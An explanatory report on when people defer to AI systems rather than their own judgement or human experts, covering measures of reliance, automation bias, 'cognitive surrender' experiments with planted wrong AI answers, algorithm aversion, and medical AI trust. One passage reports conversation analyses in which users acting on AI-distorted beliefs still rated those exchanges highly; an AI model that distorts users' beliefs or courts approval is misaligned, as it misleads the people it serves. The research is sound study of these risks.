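# When people defer to AI instead of human experts in medicine, law, education and journalism

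## What epistemic authority is and how deference is measured

Deference to artificial intelligence (AI) means adopting an AI system's judgement because the system gave it, in place of one's own judgement or another person's. People have always depended on others for knowledge they cannot check themselves. Patients trust doctors about diagnoses, clients trust lawyers about contracts, students trust teachers, and newspaper readers trust reporters. Since ChatGPT was released in late 2022, many of these people have taken their questions to it and to other large language models (LLMs), such as Claude and Gemini. LLMs are AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and reporters use them too.

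Some researchers think people follow AI too readily, others find that human experts keep most of their authority, and some philosophers argue that a person should follow whichever source is more accurate. Part of the disagreement arises because experimenters have used similar words for quite different measurements.

### Epistemic authority

An epistemic authority is a source whose word a person takes as a reason to believe something because the source is better placed to know. For example, a woman thinks her rash is an allergy, but her doctor tells her it is a fungal infection. She cannot tell the two apart, but she knows he has seen hundreds of rashes, so she believes him and buys the cream. The doctor is an epistemic authority for her, and she defers to him when she changes her mind. If she had already suspected a fungus, she would have left with the same belief and the same cream, and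 nobody could tell whether she had deferred or merely agreed. If the doctor had shown her photographs until she could see the difference herself, her reason for believing the diagnosis would have been the photographs rather than his word.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses a stricter definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. A source is an authority for a person, in a given domain at a given time, if she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach a goal, such as knowing what is wrong with her skin. That ability must come from the source being in a much better position to know than she is. Her doctor may be an authority on rashes but not on her lease, and he may lose that authority if he stops reading journals. Authority also depends on who is asking. A medical student can be an authority for a patient but not for a dermatologist. By contrast,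 an expert, on Lange's account, must know more than most people in the community.

The word "truly" in Jäger's definition excludes a confident quack, even if many patients believe him. Psychologists usually study whether people see someone or something as an authority. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, treat epistemic authority as a legitimacy that people confer on an AI system's outputs, and they coin the word "algority" for the tendency to confer it where people might otherwise turn to a human expert. A survey can show that people treat an AI system as an authority, but researchers need data on how often the system is right to show that it deserves that status.

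Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. Some require an authority to hold beliefs and to be able to give reasons for its judgements, a standard that Lange concedes current systems do not meet. Others, including Lange, require only that the source be reliably better placed to judge. Lange argues that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, so a theory that excludes them must be wrong. A defender of the stricter view could answer that people also rely on thermometers without thinking of them as authorities. This dispute has little effect on how deference is measured, since a person can take a system's answer on trust whether or not the system believes anything. Philosophers also dispute preemption, the view that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons instead of adding to them.

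### Three comparisons

Whether people prefer AI can only be judged against a specific alternative. Researchers have compared AI with a person's own judgement, AI with a human expert, and an expert who has AI with the same expert without it. Results from one comparison are often used as evidence about another.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) shows how much people's deference to an algorithm depends on the alternative. In one experiment, 403 people estimated where a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, after choosing whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the same model and themselves. Both groups were about equally confident in the model, but participants thought better of themselves than of a fellow participant.

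Researchers often use the term "algorithm aversion" to mean preferring human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. "Algorithm appreciation" means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person. People discount advice from almost anyone, so a researcher who only observes them overruling an algorithm cannot tell whether they are averse to algorithms or reluctant to take advice in general.

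The 88% figure also doesn't measure how people choose between AI and an expert, because the alternative was a random participant with no special knowledge of air travel. Comparisons with real experts are harder to interpret, as Logg and colleagues point out, because it is unclear how much weight a single doctor's opinion deserves.

Comparing an expert's performance with and without AI shows whether the AI helps that expert. If a radiologist reads scans more accurately with an AI tool than alone, the hospital still doesn't know whether patients would believe the tool over her, or whether they should. Nor does it know whether she uses the tool well, because she may still be less accurate with it than the tool is by itself.

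### From stated trust to changed answers

The easiest way to study deference is to ask people about it. Researchers generally treat trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that a source will help when one is uncertain and has something to lose, and they measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is what people do. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best course. People can also trust an adviser in general and reject a particular piece of advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

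What people say about an adviser is a poor guide to how they use its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports two forecasting studies in which people's preference for one kind of adviser did not predict whether or how they used its advice.

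A more recent experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), used real money. Participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human one, a large effect in psychology. But average donations did not differ significantly between the groups (£25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none).

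Trust may still have had an effect. Where advisers suggested an amount, the AI and the humans suggested nearly the same one, about £36, so even complete deference to either would have produced similar donations. There is also no correct amount to give to charity. Still, a researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have predicted a difference in behaviour that did not appear.

Willingness to act is one step closer to behaviour. Milella and Cabitza asked 610 people, recruited through computer science courses in Milan and by word of mouth, whether they would want AI to make decisions about them in job interviews, criminal judgments and credit assessments. People who trusted automation more were also more inclined to defer. But the survey measured both trust and deference by questionnaire, and respondents had nothing at stake in their answers. The airline experiment attached a small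 amount of money to the choice, between ten cents and a dollar.

For numerical questions, researchers can measure how far people move. They record a first estimate, show the advice, and record a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person then covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. In another of their experiments, Logg and colleagues had 202 people guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds (the true figure was 164). Someone who first guesses 143 and then moves to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight of 0.45. That was the average among participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm. The average was 0.30 among those who believed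 it came from other people, which would have moved the same person to 149. Since the advice was identical, the difference must come from the label. Designs like this come closest to isolating the "because the source gave it" part of the definition of deference.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. When an adviser is about as accurate as the person being advised, moving halfway is usually best, so a weight below 0.5 tends to reduce accuracy.

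People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a follow-up, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm drawing on 314 people's estimates, and others that it came from one person picked at random from the 314. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.34 when they thought it came from the algorithm and 0.24 when they thought it came from the single person. To be as accurate as possible, they would have needed to give the algorithm a weight close to 1 and the person a weight of about 0.5.

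The weight of advice has some technical weaknesses. When the gap between the advice and the first estimate is small, the formula divides by a small number and small changes produce absurd values, so researchers drop such cases or cap the results. These choices can affect the findings. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a weight of 0.44 on a human expert's forecast when averaging over participants and leaving out gaps below five units, but 0.55 in a pooled estimate that gives large gaps more influence. An average can also hide what individuals did. A mean of 0.4 could come from everyone moving 40% of the way to the advice, or from 40% of people adopting it and the rest ignoring it. More importantly for this report, the measure does not show whether the advice was any good.

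### Counting right and wrong changes of mind

On yes-or-no questions, a person either switches to the AI's answer or doesn't, so deference can't be measured by how far they move toward it. The simplest measure is how often the final answer matches the AI's, but many of those matches come from people who already agreed with the AI, like the patient who suspected a fungus all along. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer when their own answer was different.

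Schemmer and colleagues go further and split the disagreements by who was right. This gives two measures:

- Adoption of correct AI advice, which they call relative AI reliance (RAIR). Of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, it is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Retention of correct own judgement, or relative self-reliance (RSR). Of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, it is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

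In an invented example, a doctor judges 200 rashes as fungal or not, sees an AI system's answer to each, and then answers again. She changes her answer only where the AI's differs from it.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Doctor switches | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 26 | 26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
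| Total | | 200 | 34 | 158 |

The doctor is right in 140 cases, or 70%, without advice. With advice, she gets 8 of these wrong but 26 others right, which brings her to 158, or 79%. Her RAIR is 26 out of 40, or 65%, and her RSR is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

So the AI has helped her a good deal. But if she had copied its answer every time, for an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, she would have been right in 160 cases (80%), two more than she got. By sometimes rejecting the AI's advice, she kept 12 right answers but missed 14 corrections.

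She would have done best by switching to the AI's answer exactly when it was right and she was wrong, which would have given her 180 right answers, or 90%. Calibrated deference means following a source more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong, and perfect calibration would achieve that 90%. Schemmer and colleagues treat perfect scores on both measures as a theoretical limit because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

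In the last 20 cases, both answers are wrong, so no policy for choosing between them can get these cases right. If the doctor's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, we would expect only 12 such cases (30% of 20% of 200), and the highest accuracy a policy could reach would be 94%. The extra eight cases suggest correlated errors, which are mistakes that two judges tend to make on the same cases, so that one does not catch the other's.

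The 8 right answers that the doctor gave up are 4% of all her decisions, but 40% of the 20 cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong, the only cases in which its advice could lead her to abandon a right answer. Both figures are correct, but the first could be reported as reassuring and the second as alarming. An older scoring method gives a third figure. It counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. That adds the 20 cases the doctor had already got wrong before she saw the AI's answer, so her over-reliance becomes 28 out of 40, or 70%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used this method.

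These denominators suit different questions. A hospital manager who wants to know what share of all diagnoses went from right to wrong because of the tool needs the 4%. Someone who wants to know whether doctors can act as a check on AI needs the 40%, since the 4% would shrink as the AI improved even if doctors became no better at catching its mistakes. Suppose a newer system was wrong in only 5 of the 140 cases the doctor first got right, and she still gave way in 40% of them. She would lose 2 right answers out of 200, or 1%, and her RSR would still be 60%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in real data. After AI advice, 23 of 736 dermatology decisions, about 3%, went from right to wrong, although the physicians' RSR was only 64.6%.

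The narrower denominator leaves few cases. With only 20 cases, one extra switch changes the doctor's RSR by five percentage points.

A low RSR can also have different causes. The doctor's 8 bad switches may reflect automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or missing what it did not flag, despite available evidence against it. But if the rashes were ambiguous and she knew the AI was usually better than she was, switching may have been reasonable even though it turned out to be wrong. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to know what evidence she had.

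Both measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions do not include this step, and that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. A patient who types her symptoms into a chatbot before forming any opinion has no first answer to defend, so the experiments may understate how readily she would accept a wrong answer from it. Researchers also cannot detect deskilling, the loss of a professional's own ability through reliance on a tool, in a single session. In the example, deskilling would slowly lower the 70% that the doctor achieves alone.

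### What planted errors can show

Good AI systems make too few mistakes for a short experiment to measure how people respond to wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a system that was right 86% of the time. The system would have been wrong on about two of each participant's 16 reviews, hardly enough to calculate relative self-reliance (RSR), so the researchers selected reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. Other researchers write the wrong advice themselves. In 7 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the AI was simulated.

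Experiments with planted errors of this kind measure how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often advice is wrong in practice. Even the response may not carry over, because how much people rely on advice depends on the adviser they have. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which participants relied too much on highly skilled systems and too little on weaker ones. A participant who has noticed several mistakes in an hour may be warier than someone whose chatbot has been right for months.

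Estimating actual harm requires multiplying the share of all cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong by the share of those cases in which the person defers to the AI. In the invented example, these shares are 10% and 40%, so the person gives up a right answer in 4% of all cases. An experiment with planted errors measures only the second share, and the first has to come from records of real use. If those records showed 1% instead of 10%, a doctor who deferred just as often would give up a right answer in 0.4% of cases.

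## The view that people defer to AI too readily

Researchers who hold this view accept that following an AI system is often sensible, but they argue that people follow it without checking, almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right, and end up overconfident. This concern arose before chatbots, in research on automation in cockpits and later in hospitals.

### Automation bias

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. A pilot makes a commission error if he shuts down a healthy engine because a warning system reports a fire, although the engine's gauges look normal. A radiologist makes an omission error if she misses a visible tumour because the software marked nothing on the scan.

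In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both errors to people examining an automated aid's work less closely as they come to trust it. They concluded that both experts and novices make these errors, and that training and instructions do not prevent them.

A chatbot can lead people into either error. It may recommend the wrong drug, or recommend the right one without mentioning a dangerous interaction with another medicine. People can also ask a chatbot about almost anything, unlike a cockpit alarm.

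### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that AI allows a broader kind of dependence than offloading part of a task. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the head. Someone who uses a calculator while planning a budget offloads the arithmetic but still does the reasoning. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for cases where a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny.

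They registered their predictions in advance, then tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

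Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It added a short explanation to each answer.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a university laboratory, participants without AI got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with AI got 71% right when the AI had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. They didn't open the chat on nearly half of the puzzles, which are included in these averages. When they opened it, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

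Shaw and Nave also report that people followed wrong advice 73% of the time across all three experiments. This pooled rate is lower partly because it includes people who earned money for right answers and learned of their mistakes as they went.

Neither figure measures how often people gave up a right answer. Participants did not record a first answer, and the planted error was the one people tend to make on their own, so some who "followed" the AI would have been wrong anyway. Accuracy is a better guide. Of the participants who opened the chat and saw wrong advice, 80% followed it, so at most 20% answered correctly, compared with 46% of people working alone. If the chat users were otherwise just as good at the puzzles, wrong advice reduced their right answers by more than half. The real reduction was probably somewhat smaller, because people who enjoy effortful thinking used the chat less.

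Access to the AI also raised participants' average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to face more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In the first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust in AI multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5. The same increase in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, cut those odds by about three quarters. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, apparently because they consulted it less. Once they opened the chat, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

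In the third experiment, the researchers gave about half of the 450 participants 20 cents for each right answer, entry in a $20 lottery, and feedback after each puzzle on whether they were right. This group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

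| Share of puzzles answered correctly | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Pay and feedback improved accuracy in all three situations, but wrong advice still left paid participants 19 percentage points below their unaided accuracy, compared with 12 points for unpaid participants. The researchers measured unaided accuracy with only one puzzle per person. They also introduced pay and feedback together, so how much each contributed is unclear.

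Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of paying participants without giving them feedback. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model would almost always get wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. Across the unpaid groups in the later experiments, people with AI got 9% of the questions right, and people without it got 28% right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

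Small financial incentives slightly reduced people's reliance on AI and slightly improved their accuracy. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for paid participants who had no AI.

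### Why people might not check

Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so scrutinise them less. Human experts hesitate, qualify their advice and sometimes admit they don't know, which prompts the listener to think again. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw says AI advice carries "few markers of doubt". Marcoccia and colleagues add that a web search may turn up conflicting sources, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer.

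This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by comparing confident answers with hesitant ones. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people may simply trust the AI, or that having an answer at hand may make it feel easier to commit to one.

Checking an AI's answer also takes effort, and often requires the knowledge the person lacked when they asked. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source. But many of those summaries may not have been worth checking.

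Saving effort may not fully explain why people defer to AI. If it did, people in a hurry should defer more, but Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 participants, gives little sign of this. People with 30 seconds per puzzle opened the chat on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for people with unlimited time, and followed wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75%. The time limit did make people less accurate and, in the pooled analysis, less likely to reject wrong advice and then find the right answer.

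In a newer explanation, Lack and colleagues argue that users take the "reasoning" many chatbots display as evidence that the system understands the problem. Before answering, some LLMs generate intermediate text called a chain of thought, and the user may see a summary of it or a label such as "analysing". This text can make answers more accurate, but it does not always reflect how the model reached them, so a user who checks the steps may be checking a plausible but false account. Lack and colleagues also cite evidence that an explanation can increase trust in an AI system even when its content is random.

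Their argument is conceptual, and they do not claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference. In their view, such reasoning makes the system look capable of judgement, but people defer to it only if they also think it knows better than they do. The evidence linking this belief to deference is still weak. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, describes a study in which people who attributed knowledge or intelligence to an AI system also relied on it more, but the study did not establish that the attribution caused the reliance.

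### Authority outside the laboratory

In Milella and Cabitza's survey, trust in automation was the most consistent predictor of deference to AI, but a weak one. Its significant correlations with the measures of deference ranged from 0.15 to 0.26, so it explained at most about 7% of the variation in any of them. People who attached more importance to respect for authority were slightly less willing to let an AI judge them in a criminal case, which suggests that deference to AI is not just a general habit of obedience.

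Respondents with high trust were more likely to agree that algorithms should replace human judgement wherever possible. But they did not differ clearly from the others when asked about replacing experts in a high-risk task at which AI was consistently more accurate. The respondents answered between November 2022 and January 2024, and most were under 26, so the results may not describe today's users.

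In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain wrote the paper while at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used Claude models to rate the conversations for "authority projection", on a scale from none to severe. In a mild case, a user might tell Claude "you're the expert on this". In a moderate case, the user regularly places Claude's judgement above their own, and in a severe case, the user treats Claude as a sovereign or divine authority.

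Severe authority projection appeared in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Researchers sorted 539 flagged conversations by the role users gave Claude, and the most common was expert, mentor or adviser. Some users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

These figures are weak evidence about ordinary deference, because someone who asks Claude about a dose, reads the answer and takes the pills may leave no sign of deference in the log. Treating an AI system as an authority isn't necessarily a mistake either, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge by comparing it to the way people treat doctors.

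Anthropic found that where users projected more authority onto Claude, problematic conversations were more likely to contain signs that the user had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. Such signs appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all conversations. Anthropic cautions that it sees only snapshots of people's interactions and cannot directly confirm harm. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave higher-than-average approval to those with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. If that pattern is general, companies that rely on user ratings may not notice the problem.

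### Whether following is a mistake

Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. In their first experiment, access to the AI raised participants' accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14 when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right about half the time, participants with access averaged about 51%, five points better than those without. If people responded the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, they would average about 67%.

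However, average accuracy does not fully answer the complaint that people defer too readily. Participants followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time, so they did little to distinguish the two. With pay and feedback, the rates were 92% and 58%, which shows that people can be more discriminating. But the feedback also let participants learn that the AI was unreliable. Participants without feedback had less reason to doubt the AI, so they were not necessarily careless to follow it.

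Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants' behaviour cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was almost always wrong, but participants did not know that. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, all three failed on the hardest questions but were often right on the rest, so someone used to those models had good reason to expect a correct answer. The effect of payment is better evidence that people defer too readily. Paid participants saw advice of the same quality and received no feedback, yet they did better, so at least some unpaid participants could have been more careful. The improvement was only a few percentage points.

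Another objection is that a puzzle with little or nothing at stake is unlike professional work. It may be reasonable not to check an answer when a mistake costs at most 10 cents. Professionals know their field and have to answer for their mistakes, and earlier research on automation found that accountability reduces over-reliance. Shaw describes the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*).

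Still, work often lacks the immediate feedback that Shaw and Nave's paid participants received. A doctor may not learn for months, or ever, that a diagnosis was wrong. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets a decline in what students retained from maths problems as a sign of surrender outside the laboratory. Trials in which physicians receive wrong advice test more directly whether training and responsibility protect people from surrender.

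## The view that human experts keep their authority

Other researchers argue that people prefer human judgement even when a machine is at least as accurate, so they often ignore advice that would have helped them. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with human judges on questions such as who would do well academically or violate parole, and found that the formulas did better. A 2000 review of 136 studies of health and behaviour found that the formulas had an average advantage of 10%. Yet *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that experts and laypeople often kept using human forecasts.

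### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people give up on algorithms because they see the algorithms make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of business school admissions officers. They used information about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, to predict each one's eventual percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information.

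One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the true result after each. Another group saw the model's predictions and the true results, a third saw the model's predictions alongside their own, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's predictions for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

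Neither the participants nor the model predicted well. Among participants who saw both sets of results during practice, the model's predictions were off by an average of 23 percentiles and their own by 27. Using the model for the ten paid predictions would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among participants who had no practice. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

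Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between the model and another participant. They also found it when the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice the model's. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform, and 83% of them saw the model do better. These people still chose the model less often than people who had never seen its results, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

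The researchers compare this to a driver who forgives her own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake. Earlier writers had suggested that people want perfect forecasts, or that they expect a person to learn from a mistake but an algorithm to repeat it.

The human forecasters in these experiments were not experts, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether experts keep their authority. However, *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, a follow-up by the same team, cites two earlier studies in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to algorithms'.

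### A doctor and a computer of equal accuracy

Medicine provides more direct evidence. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered some people a free stress diagnosis by a human and others one by a computer, and stated the same accuracy for both. Of those offered the human, 40% accepted, compared with 26% of those offered the computer. So the computer put off about a third of the people who would have accepted a human. Because the offer was real, this is stronger evidence than a questionnaire about hypothetical doctors.

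Longoni and colleagues attribute the reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about a patient. A man who thinks he reacts oddly to medicines may expect a doctor to allow for this but a computer to treat him like the average patient. In support of this account, they found that people who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant to use medical AI. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision.

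The Harvard Business Review article *For patients to trust medical AI they need to understand it* reports that people see AI's medical decisions as a black box but wrongly believe they know how doctors make theirs.

Critics pointed out that participants in some of Longoni and colleagues' experiments preferred the AI when it outperformed the human. In a reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni and colleagues agreed that people do not always reject medical AI, but argued that people count the use of AI as a drawback, which better performance or a lower price can outweigh. In one experiment, participants chose among providers that differed in price, in accuracy and in whether they were human. Whether the provider was human mattered most, with accuracy a close second and price far behind. But accuracy ranged only from 81%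 to 87%, and it would probably have mattered more if it had varied more.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference in their experiments on algorithm appreciation, both when people guessed a stranger's weight and in other tasks. They asked 215 people to forecast the chart positions of pop songs and gave everyone the same advice. The average weight of advice was 0.37 when participants thought it came from an algorithm and 0.21 when they thought it came from other people. Another 286 people predicted how much a fictional man or woman would like a potential date, and the average weight was 0.38 for advice attributed to an algorithm and 0.26 for advice attributed to people. When the researchers described the dating experiment to 119 academics, many of them specialists in decision-making, the academics predicted on average that participants would give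 more weight to the human advice.

These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the model's results either preferred it to the human or were roughly indifferent. People seem willing to try an algorithm but quick to drop it once they see it fail. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers have cited Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it never claimed.

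The results also depend on whom the algorithm is compared with. In both Dietvorst and colleagues' study and Logg and colleagues' airline experiment, participants were more inclined to choose the algorithm over another participant than over themselves. Neither team offered a doctor or lawyer as the alternative, so the same people might still prefer an expert to an algorithm.

The kind of task matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation*, a 2025 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, tries to explain the mixed results with two conditions. Co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need to be personalised. Otherwise, they prefer the human.

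To test this, the researchers gathered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much personalisation the task needed. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting. Where either condition was not met, *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) reports that people preferred humans by an average of half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64% of the time.

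People predictably prefer AI when they think it is better. The personalisation condition is more informative because it explains why people might reject a machine they know is accurate. It also fits the dating experiment. Although romance is very personal, participants were predicting a stranger's tastes, so the algorithm could not overlook anything unique about the participants themselves. Longoni and colleagues likewise found no resistance to medical AI when the patient was someone else.

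Whether a task is personal doesn't fully explain whose advice people prefer. Himmelstein and Budescu found that people preferred human advice when forecasting politics and algorithmic advice when forecasting economics, though neither subject is personal. Perhaps people think economics is mostly about numbers, while politics requires understanding people.

### Whether aversion has weakened

Most of the experiments described so far predate ChatGPT, and their "algorithms" were formulas or unnamed computers. People who now talk to an AI system every day might feel differently. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of experiments on consumers. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to the human alternative. By the same bell-curve calculation, the human would get the better rating about 56% of the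 time.

This aversion has shrunk, especially in judgements of AI's competence, and was close to zero in the most recent studies. It was also smaller in more realistic experiments, so some of the earlier aversion may have come from asking people about imagined situations. But the average could still be near zero if people strongly preferred humans in some fields and AI in others. The researchers found more negative responses in transport and public safety than in business and management. The two reviews' findings also differ on robots, which drew the most negative responses in *Not all AI is created equal* but made people more favourable to AI in *AI aversion or appreciation*.

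Experiments with LLMs have produced mixed results. In the charity experiment described earlier, people rated ChatGPT-5.5 as much more trustworthy than a human adviser, but the human was only another participant. By contrast, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes two experiments in which 2,280 people read identical medical advice. They rated it as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed that an AI system had written it, even with a physician's involvement, than if they believed that it came from a physician alone.

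That last detail is in tension with Longoni and colleagues' finding that people accept AI when it only supports a doctor. A newer study suggests that the kind of support matters. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in the eye images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before deciding. Suggesting a diagnosis lowered average trust in the doctor's decisions from 5.37 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale. It also made people more worried that the process neglected what was unique about them.

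In a second experiment, with 570 people, the suggested diagnosis did not reduce trust in the doctor if she had examined the images before seeing the AI's output. Many participants explained that a wrong suggestion might bias the doctor, which is also what researchers on automation bias worry about. However, the suggested diagnosis did not significantly reduce people's willingness to follow the doctor's advice in either experiment. The loss of trust was small and might not change what patients do.

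Surveys also show that many people want a doctor in charge. In Kirchberger's *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026), 63% of 524 American adults said they would most trust a doctor working without AI to make a complex diagnosis. People's general aversion to AI has weakened, but in medicine they still trust human experts more. They may not act on this preference, as with other stated preferences.

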